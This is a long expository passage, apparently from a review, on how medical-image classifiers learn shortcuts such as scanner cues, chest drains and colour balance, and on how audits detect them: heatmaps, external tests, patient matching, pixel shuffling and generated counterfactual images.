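One fair objection is that none of these experiments tested heatmaps under the most favorable conditions. An auditor looking for artifacts has a different task from a doctor making a diagnosis, and training might help. The mammography study gives this some support, since experienced readers were harder to mislead with or without heatmaps. But in Adebayo and colleagues' study, telling people what to look for didn't lower their ratings of the faulty classifier when they had heatmaps.

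Reviewers report artifacts when asked to look for them. In *PulmoX-Net*, which describes a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of correctly classified images and noted artifact-driven attention in 9% of them. But without the same count for a network known not to rely on artifacts, we can't tell whether 9% indicates a problem or is the normal rate of false alarms.

Another reply is that investigators should look at many maps instead of one. The clinicians in the Michigan trial saw only three cases with a biased model, too few to notice that it classified all the oldest patients the same way. Someone with a thousand maps, especially if software had grouped them, might have seen that the maps highlighted bones mainly in older patients.

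Looking at more heatmaps makes a rare cue harder to miss, but it doesn't correct a method like guided backpropagation, which consistently highlights tags the network ignores.

The reply that better methods exist has the most experimental support. SHAP and Attri-Net clearly outperformed the gradient methods on planted cues. SHAP also works on a classifier that someone else has trained, but Attri-Net replaces the classifier, so a hospital couldn't use it to audit a product it had bought. Sun and colleagues didn't test either method on people, though they describe such experiments as the ultimate assessment of whether an explanation is useful.

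Methods that search for concepts automatically, such as those of Pahde and colleagues, could reduce the need to guess the artifact in advance. Adebayo and colleagues briefly tried an older method, ACE, which cuts images into segments and treats them as candidate concepts. It separated the planted tag from its surroundings in only 25% of the images they tested, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

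*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used information theory to measure how well explanations distinguish networks that rely on an artifact from networks that don't. The explanations often contained substantial information about the artifact, but in a form that people often couldn't perceive. Software might be able to detect this information, but the paper's comparison requires networks already known to use the artifact, which someone auditing a hospital's classifier wouldn't have.

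## What does testing at another hospital miss?

In the planted-artifact experiments, heatmaps were little help to people who didn't already suspect an artifact. Testing a classifier at another hospital has a better reputation. *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology*, a review of AI in cancer imaging, calls independent testing at several centres "the non-negotiable minimum standard". It argues that a model may rely on a surgical clip, a text annotation or one scanner's noise, and that its performance will collapse at an institution without them.

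Testing at another hospital reveals a shortcut only if the second hospital lacks it. Many shortcuts come from how doctors everywhere treat sick patients, so the second hospital may well have them too.

### A shortcut that works at both hospitals

Suppose that two hospitals each take 30% of their chest X-rays with portable scanners, and that 10% of the portable X-rays and 2% of the others show a disease. A classifier ignores the lungs and only checks for the word PORTABLE. Out of 1,000 X-rays, 300 are portable and 30 of those show the disease, while 14 of the other 700 do. By the formula for a single yes-or-no cue,

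$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac12+\frac12\left(\frac{30}{44}-\frac{270}{956}\right)=0.70$$

The AUC is 0.70 at both hospitals, so the generalization gap is zero. Testing at twenty more hospitals with the same practices would not change that. But if the classifier flags every portable scan and no others, it misses all 14 sick patients who had an ordinary X-ray.

Computing the AUC separately for portable scans and other scans at the first hospital would expose it. Every X-ray within each group gets the same score, so both AUCs are 0.5. This only requires a record of which scans were portable.

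### Can a COVID-19 detector take its shortcuts along?

DeGrave and colleagues looked for cues that might still be present in X-rays from another hospital. They trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the projection of an X-ray, and these networks achieved AUCs of at least 0.949 on the outside dataset. A COVID-19 detector could therefore also recognise these cues in X-rays from a new source, and they warned that external testing alone "may be insufficient to detect poorly behaved models".

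However, a shortcut keeps working only if the cue also predicts the disease in the same direction at the new hospital, which this experiment didn't test. For projection, the direction was reversed. The beam entered from the front in 26% of the GitHub X-rays, most of which were positive, and in 40% of the negative X-rays from the NIH, according to DeGrave and colleagues' published dataset summary. In the Valencia data, the beam entered from the front in 58.1% of the positive X-rays and 4.7% of the negative ones.

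If a detector learned from the first dataset only to treat such X-rays as less likely to be positive, its AUC would be about 0.57 on that dataset and 0.23 in Valencia. An external test would easily catch this shortcut, and the detector would even score worse than random guessing.

Shoulder position is a better example of a shortcut that transfers. Moving the shoulders up had raised a detector's output, and the team found that shoulders were higher in positive X-rays in both datasets. Patient positioning may therefore account for part of the detectors' external AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70, but the team didn't measure how much.

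### A gap without a shortcut

Classifiers can also do worse at a new hospital even if they haven't used a shortcut. The review *Chest radiographs and machine learning* lists differences in equipment, patients and the mix of diseases as reasons a model may do well in one place and badly in another.

The mix of mild and severe cases can have a large effect on a classifier's sensitivity. Suppose a classifier uses only signs of disease and detects 90% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones at every hospital. Its sensitivity will be 75% at a hospital where 70% of cases are severe, but 55% at one where 30% are. The British COVID-19 model tested in Granada also did better on severe cases, missing a third of them but most of the mild ones.

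Labeling errors can have a similar effect. A classifier that ranks every sick patient above every healthy one has an AUC of 1. If 20% of the X-rays that a hospital labels positive are actually from healthy patients, the classifier will rank those no higher than the other healthy patients, so the wrong labels alone will lower its AUC by 0.10, to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

The three hospital systems that Zech and colleagues compared differed in all these ways.

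| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 11.9% | 46.1% | 3.7% |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) | 4.2% | 59.7% | 0.7% |
| Who labelled the reports | NIH software | Software trained on 405 reports | Human curators |

Mount Sinai's patients were older and evidently sicker than the NIH's, but its rate of consolidation, 14 times the NIH's, probably also reflects a different way of labelling reports. Any of these differences could have contributed to the fall in AUC from 0.802 to 0.717 when the network trained at Mount Sinai was tested at the NIH. Zech and colleagues say their main limitation is that they couldn't fully assess what other factors contributed to the differences between hospitals.

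### Thirty-nine cases of pneumonia

An external test can also be too small to detect a gap. Indiana supplied 3,807 X-rays, but only 39 were positive for pneumonia. Each positive X-ray has a share of negative ones that the classifier scores lower, and the AUC is the average of these shares. At Indiana, it is an average of only 39 numbers, so adding thousands of healthy patients would barely make it more precise.

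The network trained at the NIH had an AUC of 0.750 there and 0.725 at Indiana, which Zech and colleagues describe as comparable. The 95% confidence interval at Indiana runs from 0.644 to 0.807, so the result is consistent with anything from a loss of about 0.11 to a gain of about 0.06. At Mount Sinai, which had thousands of positive X-rays, the interval was only 0.683 to 0.706. The network clearly did worse there, but the Indiana result is weak evidence that it generalizes.

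The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. To halve it, the team would have needed about 156 positive X-rays. At Indiana's rate of pneumonia, they would have had to test about 15,000 patients to find that many.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

Dividing the first hospital's patients into groups can reveal some of the problems that external tests miss. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) did this for collapsed lungs in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They use "hidden stratification" to describe groups of patients within a diagnosis that the labels don't distinguish and on which a model may perform differently.

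A radiologist reviewed the false positives and false negatives that Zech's reproduction of CheXNet produced on the NIH X-rays, and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the network had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then recorded whether there was a drain in every case in the test set.

| Collapsed lungs | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
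| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall AUC of 0.87 mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did worst on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger and would benefit most from a warning.

A test at another hospital could easily miss this, because drains are the usual treatment for a collapsed lung. And if the test did show a drop, it might look like an ordinary difference between patients. With the same healthy X-rays for comparison, the overall AUC is the average of the two group AUCs, weighted by the number of cases in each. If 80% of cases have a drain, that gives 0.91, and if 20% do, 0.80. (The reported overall figure is 0.87 and not 0.91, so the three AUCs probably don't rest on exactly the same labels or images.)

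Heatmaps did not contribute to this discovery. The published CheXNet heatmap of a patient with a chest tube was too coarse to reveal the problem.

The difference between the groups doesn't prove that the network looked for tubes. In patients without a drain, the collapse may be smaller and harder to see, and the researchers give the quality of the labels as another possible reason. A further study could collect X-rays of patients who have a drain for some other reason, such as fluid around the lungs, and count how often the network reports a collapsed lung.

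Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to automate the search. They took the network's internal features for all the X-rays with collapsed lungs, sorted them into clusters and compared the error rates. Drains appeared in 84% of the X-rays in the cluster with few errors and in 17% of those in the cluster with many. The approach resembles SpRAy but needs no heatmaps. This evidence has the same weakness, because the team already knew about the drains. The method was less successful on a set of bone X-rays, where the share of images with metal implants was nearly the same in both clusters (26% and 29%).

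### Hip fractures after matching

A related method is to choose the test patients so that a suspected shortcut can't help the classifier. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) did this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, with 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture.

They started with a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced its features for each X-ray to ten numbers, and fitted simple models that predicted fractures from those numbers. They also tried to predict 19 other things from the same features, including the patient's age, whether the patient had recently fallen, and how the hospital had handled the scan, and did better than chance on all of them. The AUC was 1.00 for which model of scanner was used, 0.79 for whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority, and 0.78 for the fracture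 itself.

Most of these variables were linked to fractures. A model given only hospital variables, such as the scanner and the order priority, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

To find out how much of the image model's 0.78 depended on such links, the team built new test sets. Each contained the same 207 X-rays with a fracture and about as many without one. For each fracture, they picked the most similar X-ray without a fracture, using Gower's measure of how much two patients $a$ and $b$ differ:

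$$d(a,b)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}d_k(a,b)$$

For a category such as the scanner, $d_k$ is 0 if the two patients match and 1 if they don't. For a number such as age, it is the difference between the patients divided by the range in the data. If ages span 80 years, an 80-year-old and a 76-year-old on different scanners differ by (0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.525 on those two variables. If they share a scanner, they differ by only 0.025. The pairing therefore strongly favours patients who had the same kind of care.

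| Matched on | X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 416 | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 416 | 0.67 |
| Also scanner, order priority and other hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 |

After full matching, the model did no better than chance (AUC confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), so it had apparently detected almost nothing of the fractures themselves. A hospital that checked only for differences by age and sex, as many audits do, would have seen an AUC of 0.76 and found nothing wrong.

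Matching might make the test harder for any network, for instance because the healthy patients who remain have other injuries. As a control, the team applied the same procedure to a hip-fracture network that William Gale and colleagues had trained in Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. This suggests that a network that does detect fractures can pass, though the control is imperfect because the team had fewer variables to match on in Adelaide.

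The Mount Sinai model was also weak by design, because Badgeley and colleagues wanted to compare many models quickly rather than build the best one. It learned from only 572 X-rays with fractures, which the team had shrunk to 299×299 pixels, whereas the Adelaide network worked on a sharp close-up of the hip joint. The Mount Sinai result shows that a respectable AUC can come entirely from the circumstances of a scan, but not that fracture detectors usually work this way.

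Like the chest-drain audit, the matching experiment used no heatmaps, and it doesn't identify which cue the classifier used. Matching on pain and falls also happened to even out fracture rates between the two most common scanners, so the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 could be due to the scanners rather than the symptoms.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. The Adelaide network had an overall sensitivity of 98.1%. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a radiologist sort the fractures by type, its sensitivity was 90.0% for subtle fractures, the ones doctors would most want help with.

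### Groups that nobody recorded

Matching and grouping require knowing which scanner took an image or whether the patient had a drain. Badgeley and colleagues note that the largest public X-ray collections don't include scanner settings or hospital variables. The radiologist in the chest-drain audit had to label the drains by hand.

Recent work treats failures that fall outside recorded categories as the main obstacle. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always match the categories available to developers, and that most training methods for protecting the worst-off group require the groups to be known or reasonably approximated. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) says that tests by recorded category miss failures caused by properties of the image signal, which clinical records don't contain.

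An alternative is to cluster a network's internal features, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* objects that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so the features may no longer contain the difference an auditor is looking for. However, the evidence suggests that features do retain differences between scanners and between hospitals. In the hip X-rays, the scanner was the largest source of variation in the features. The objection is more convincing for subtle changes in image quality that reduce accuracy without forming a cluster of their own.

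### When the second hospital joins the training data

A common response to a generalization gap is to add X-rays from the second hospital to the training data. *When More is Less* found that this often backfired, and it shows how the added data can strengthen a shortcut.

Suppose 7% of patients at hospital A have pneumonia and 1% at hospital B. A network trained on both can lower its loss by raising its scores for all X-rays from A relative to those from B. This improves its predictions for sick patients at A and healthy ones at B, whom the researchers call the shortcut group, but worsens them for healthy patients at A and sick ones at B, the leftover group. The network will therefore tend to miss pneumonia at hospital B.

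An average can hide this, so the researchers measured accuracy separately for the four groups and reported the lowest value. They made 108 comparisons, one for each combination of six dataset pairs, nine diagnoses and two choices of starting hospital. In 47 of them, adding the second hospital lowered the worst group's accuracy, even though the test included that hospital. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose in the shortcut group and fell in the leftover group. Better recognition of disease should not produce that pattern, so it is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

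Performance at other hospitals fell more often for pneumonia than for enlarged hearts, although both conditions differed in frequency between hospitals. The researchers suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so a network gains more from identifying the hospital. Zech had made a similar guess about the word PORTABLE.

Giving both hospitals the same rate of disease helped in 45 of the 47 bad cases, but the two-hospital network then did better than one trained at a single hospital in only 33. The researchers had to discard X-rays of healthy patients to balance the rates, which partly explains why that number wasn't higher.

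The study is also relevant to the metal tokens. The researchers trained a network to identify which dataset an X-ray came from using a small square at the centre of the image, where there is normally no token.

| Size of the square (pixels) | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dataset out of four | 99.4% | 97.4% | 90.4% | 79.6% | 73.0% |

With the smallest square, the network could still tell the Boston, Stanford, NIH and Spanish X-rays apart 99.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The network therefore doesn't need tokens to recognise a hospital, and erasing them would not remove the shortcut. A heatmap that highlighted a token would have shown a real cue, but only one of many.

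### Predicting the gap by scrambling the pixels

Many developers have no data from a second hospital. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate how well a classifier would perform at another hospital using only data from the hospital where it was developed.

They shuffle the pixels of every image at random and train a second network on the result. Shuffling destroys all shapes, so no one could recognise a lung, but it keeps the number of dark and bright pixels. If the second network still predicts the disease, it must be using overall brightness or contrast, which the researchers assume depends on the scanner and won't carry over to another hospital. They subtract whatever this network achieves above chance:

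$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{estimated}}=\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{internal}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{shuffled}}+0.5$$

They tried this on X-rays, CT scans, heart recordings, lung sounds and discharge notes, in eleven pairings of training data with outside data. These are six of them:

| Training data | Outside data | Internal AUC | Shuffled | Estimate | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston X-rays | Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
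| Stanford X-rays | Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Boston and NIH X-rays | Stanford | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | Toronto | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for lung scarring | Another department | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart recordings | Another hospital | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, the internal AUCs were 0.20 too high and the estimates were 0.04 too low. The second average slightly understates the size of the estimates' errors, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Individual estimates ranged from 0.18 too low to 0.04 too high, and in three of the eleven pairings the estimate was no more accurate than the internal AUC. Still, a developer with the public COVID-19 data could have learned from the shuffled images that an AUC of 0.99 was unreliable.

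The subtraction is a rule of thumb, because a network that sees intact images may rely on the lungs and ignore the brightness, even if brightness alone would give an AUC of 0.63. Brightness can also be a sign of disease, since an enlarged heart or a cloudy lung adds white pixels. The team checked this by testing the shuffled-image networks on shuffled images from the outside hospitals. The average AUC there was 0.52, so most of what these networks had learned did not transfer.

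Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect a cue that leaves the number of dark and bright pixels unchanged. A laterality marker could be such a cue. If two hospitals use markers of the same size and brightness but with different lettering, or place them in different corners, a network can easily tell the X-rays apart, but shuffling the pixels removes the difference.

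## What do edited and generated images show that heatmaps do not?

Laterality markers from two hospitals can have the same size and brightness but different lettering. To test whether a classifier uses the lettering, an investigator can replace it without changing the rest of the X-ray and see whether the prediction changes. A heatmap can't show this, because it could highlight the same spot whether the classifier responded to the letter's shape, brightness or position. The edited image also shows how much the prediction changes.

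A bright spot on a heatmap sometimes reflects the heatmap method more than the classifier. Some images in HAM10000, a collection of dermoscopic photographs, have a ruler in the upper right corner. *CAMEO* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing skin conditions, reports that Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, consistently highlights the ruler, and attributes this to the method's strong response to sharp edges. Erasing the ruler and running the classifier again would show whether the classifier's answers depended on the ruler.

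The two approaches overlap. SHAP, for example, makes many crude edits by hiding regions of an image. But it reduces their effects to one number per region, which doesn't show what kind of change in that region would alter the diagnosis.

### The logic of an edit test

Let $s(x)$ be the classifier's output for image $x$ in log odds, and let $x'$ be the same image with one feature changed. The effect of the edit is

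$$\Delta=s(x')-s(x)$$

and the odds of disease change by a factor of $e^{\Delta}$. If adding a marker raises the log odds from −3 to −1, the odds rise 7.4-fold and the probability goes from 4.7% to 26.9%. The patient, the scanner and the lungs are the same in both images, so only the edit can explain the difference.

However, an edit may change more than the intended feature. Covering a marker with a black rectangle also adds the rectangle, and a classifier that has never seen one might react to it. Suppose covering the marker lowers the log odds by 2, and covering equally large areas of empty background lowers them by 1.7 on average. Then most of the effect probably comes from the rectangle. More natural edits reduce this problem. The marker swaps in COVID-19 X-rays used markers from real X-rays, and Winkler's team drew on real skin with ink.

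A classifier may use a feature even if erasing that feature from an image doesn't change the output. For example, a pneumonia classifier might add 3 to its score if an X-ray contains a metal token, the word PORTABLE or both. Erasing only the token or only the word from an X-ray that has both wouldn't change the score, but adding a token to an X-ray that has neither would raise it by 3. Investigators should therefore try adding a feature as well as removing it.

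### Training a generator to change the answer

To test a classifier by editing images by hand, a researcher must already suspect a particular cue. Generating counterfactual images avoids this requirement because a network determines what changes. Some methods include the classifier in the generator's training, unlike the CycleGAN that redrew COVID-19 X-rays. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues modified one such method, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration.

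They divided the classifier's output $f(x)$, a probability, into ten equal bins. The generator $G$ receives an image $x$ and a target bin $c$, and returns an altered image. Let $t_c$ be the centre of the target bin, between 0.05 and 0.95, and $b(x)$ the bin that contains the classifier's present output for $x$. Training adjusts the generator to reduce

$$L_G=\lambda_{\text{GAN}}L_{\text{GAN}}+\lambda_{\text{rec}}L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_f L_f$$

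The last term makes the classifier give the requested answer:

$$L_f=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(t_c\,\Vert\,f(G(x,c))\big)\big],\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(t\Vert p)=t\ln\frac{t}{p}+(1-t)\ln\frac{1-t}{1-p}$$

Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a mole a melanoma probability of 0.82 and the target is 0.05. Returning the photograph unaltered gives a loss of 1.44, while returning an altered version that scores 0.08 gives a loss of 0.007.

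On its own, this term would allow the generator to draw a different mole. The reconstruction term keeps the image close to the original:

$$L_{\text{rec}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-G(x,b(x))\rVert_1+\lVert x-G(G(x,c),b(x))\rVert_1\big]$$

If the target matches the classifier's current prediction for an image, the generator should return that image unchanged. As with CycleGAN, changing the image to a different target and then back should also return the original.

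The remaining term, $L_{\text{GAN}}=-\mathbb{E}[D(G(x,c))]$, keeps the image realistic. The discriminator $D$ learns to score real images above generated ones by reducing

$$L_D=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,1-D(x))+\max(0,1+D(G(x,c)))\big]$$

The team gave the reconstruction term a weight of 3 and the other two terms a weight of 1. They had lowered the reconstruction weight from the 100 suggested in the method's original paper until they could see the alterations. The size of the visible changes therefore depends partly on a setting the team chose by eye.

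### Five skin classifiers and two dermatologists

The team used this generator to audit five skin-cancer classifiers and published the final version of the audit as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Three team members, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, had also audited the COVID-19 detectors.

DeepDerm reproduces the Stanford network from the ruler story, with the same training data. ModelDerm is an academic classifier, and a later version received approval in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are smartphone apps. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, is a smaller imitation of the system that won a melanoma competition in 2020.

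For each of five classifiers, the team trained one generator on 20,260 dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive and another on 889 ordinary clinical photographs. For each photograph, the generator made one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Two dermatologists discarded images with visible flaws. They then compared 960 pairs, one per classifier for each of 192 photographs, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version it had called malignant.

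Each dermatologist recorded how the two versions differed. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words. The team turned these descriptions into a list of options for the remaining pairs, though the dermatologists could still add new ones. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so the whole task would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical meaning |
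|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Dermatologists use it the same way |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Dermatologists use it the same way |
| Irregular network of pigment | More malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images | Dermatologists use it the same way |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | More malignant, most clearly for SIIM-ISIC | A known sign of melanoma |
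| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Direction varied by classifier | May reflect age or sun exposure, but not part of diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually more benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant on clinical ones | May indicate the part of the body |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Direction varied by classifier | Often lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin on clinical images | More malignant | Lighting, camera settings or skin tone |

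A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The exception in the table was ModelDerm, which was not trained on dermoscopic images.

Colour balance is the clearest artifact here. Brown spots and hair belong to the patient, so they may be shortcuts but aren't artifacts. Darker surrounding skin could come from the lighting or from the patient's skin tone. In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two by changing the brightness of images, but the results depended on how they changed it.

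Rulers and ink are not among the ten highest-ranked features overall for dermoscopic images, although DeepDerm was trained on the same data as the network in the ruler story. This is weak evidence against the story, because the ranking combined results from five classifiers and 100 images, and DeGrave warns that the method reveals little about features that rarely appear in the images.

### How the team checked the findings

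To test the finding about pinkness directly, the team shifted only the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the classifiers again. DeepDerm made more benign predictions for pinker images and Scanoma made more malignant ones, as they had with the generated pairs.

This test also showed that the number of pairs in which a feature changes is a poor measure of its effect. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but DeepDerm's output changed the most on average, falling by 0.17. The dermatologists usually agreed on whether a feature mattered and in which direction, but they differed in how often they noted it.

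The team could not reliably edit most of the other features, such as the pigment network, separately. Retraining a generator produced the same features, which suggests they weren't accidents of one training run, but this is weaker evidence than an edit would give.

DeGrave and colleagues first tried heatmaps on SIIM-ISIC, comparing expected gradients, SHAP and Grad-CAM, and learned only that the classifier might be focusing on the lesion, though perhaps not always. Generated versions of the same photographs pointed to darker pigment, more colours, redness and a blue-white veil. These features all lie on the lesion, so even a perfect heatmap could not have distinguished them. The comparison is informal, however, because no independent readers judged the heatmaps.

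### Eyeliner and collarbones

Google researchers built a similar method, StylEx, which changes one feature at a time and ranks the features by their effect on the classifier. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) report that thicker eyeliner in photographs of eyes lowered the predicted level of hemoglobin, a protein in the blood. Women wear more makeup and tend to have less hemoglobin than men, so eyeliner is a shortcut that few people would have thought to test.

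In chest X-rays, the method linked a classifier's predictions of the patient's race to the position of the collarbones. The collarbones look different depending on whether the beam enters from the front or the back, and the researchers confirmed that the mix of these projections differed by race in their data. Lang and Cole-Lewis present such findings as hypotheses, not proof of a cause. Still, a panel of experts recognised possible confounders in the generated images without guessing them beforehand.

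### Edits with diffusion models

Recent studies often use diffusion models, which are trained to remove random noise added to images, guided by text or a list of features. To edit an X-ray, researchers can add some noise to it and have the model remove the noise while following a description such as "right upper lobe mass".

*PRISM* (2025) used a diffusion model to remove medical devices from chest X-rays. The original classifier still reported devices in the edited images, while a classifier retrained with generated images correctly reported none. The original classifier had probably learned to treat fluid around the lungs as a sign of a device, because the two often occurred together in its training data. This reverses the usual shortcut, in which a classifier treats a device as a sign of disease. Traces of the devices that survived the edit could also explain the original classifier's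 answers.

Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured the size of such effects for skin images in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. Their diffusion model has seven adjustable settings, one for each feature on a dermatologists' checklist for melanoma. Turning the pigmentation setting from lowest to highest raised the log odds of melanoma in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020. The average rise was 3.12, which multiplies the odds by about 23. In six classifiers trained on HAM10000, the average rise was 4.01.

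They also tried changing only the overall colour of the generated images, which is the edit most like a change of camera or lighting. In six of the ISIC classifiers, this moved the log odds by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, or a factor of 2.3 to 12 in the odds. This agrees with the earlier audit's finding on colour balance. They didn't add or remove ink or rulers.

### What do pretrained encoders retain?

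A pretrained encoder converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers can test for scanner or hospital cues by training a simple classifier on the embeddings. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a linear classifier trained on chest X-ray embeddings identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with 85.7% accuracy and the institution, out of 37, with 46.6% accuracy.

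Guessing with equal probability would be right 6.7% and 2.7% of the time. If one company made most of the scanners, always naming that company would do much better than 6.7%, and the first result would be less impressive. A diagnostic classifier can also be a single linear layer on top of an encoder, and it could use the scanner information just as easily. Whether it does depends on how strongly the scanner predicts disease in the training data.

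Two vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, also showed signs of shortcuts. The signs appeared in heatmaps of image similarity for PubMedCLIP and in probes of the model's layers for MedCLIP.

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested two pretrained chest X-ray models, ELIXR-B and Ark+, on edited images. They used a diffusion model to add one disease to X-rays with no reported findings, then checked whether the scores for *other* diseases changed. ELIXR-B's scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose most, by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ changed least, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all findings by 20 to 58 points.

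These edits concern disease rather than markers or scanners, so they don't show whether either model uses artifacts. They suggest that the models treat one sign of illness as evidence for many others.

### Does the generator add biases of its own?

The main objection to generated images is that an edit can change more than was requested, as the RoentMod results show. When Cooke and colleagues asked for a lung mass, a hernia or another finding, the generator also enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of images for most findings. A model that then raises its score for an enlarged heart may be correct. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited X-rays realistic, but the test included no real X-rays for comparison, and Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may contain changes too subtle for people to see. A useful control would be to pass X-rays through the generator without asking for any disease.

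Rahman's generator had similar faults. At first, about 80% of the generated images in a test set had colours outside the normal range of real photographs. A correction reduced this to 7% to 13%. The pigmentation setting also changed the blue-white veil more than twice as much as it changed pigmentation, as measured by a separate network. A later analysis attributed only 3% to 18% of the setting's effect on melanoma scores to the veil, but left most of the variation in the scores unexplained.

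Researchers can test a generator on classifiers whose cues they know. DeGrave's team trained a classifier on images without dots, then added a red dot to every melanoma in the generator's training data. The original version of Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration altered the dot, which would have misled an investigator into thinking the classifier used it. Its discriminator compared generated images with real ones that had received the requested prediction, so the generator imitated everything typical of that group. In the modified version, the discriminator compared them with all real images, and the generator did not alter the dot.

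Rahman and colleagues tested their audit on 16 control classifiers, each trained to detect one known feature, and it identified the right feature in all 16. It also did so for 12 more classifiers with labels from a different network. An earlier control for the blue-white veil failed because the veil was so rare that the images labelled as having more of it differed mainly in their blood vessels and pigment, and the classifier learned those instead.

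They also audited 18 classifiers trained on shuffled melanoma labels, which had nothing real to learn. Some of these also had statistically significant responses to the edits, and four would have passed as pigmentation detectors under one of the audit's own rules. But the six melanoma classifiers in this comparison responded about four times as strongly to pigmentation as the shuffled ones, relative to the normal spread of each classifier's scores. A response to a generated image therefore needs to be clearly larger than those of such a control, as well as statistically significant.

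A generator can also miss a cue because it can't draw the change. DeGrave notes that generators of this type handle large changes of shape poorly, such as making a lesion bigger. The red-dot test checked only for false alarms. To measure missed cues, researchers would have to train a classifier that relies on the dot and see whether the generator adds or removes it. Sun and colleagues ran a test of this kind, and Gifsplanation did worse than SHAP and Attri-Net.
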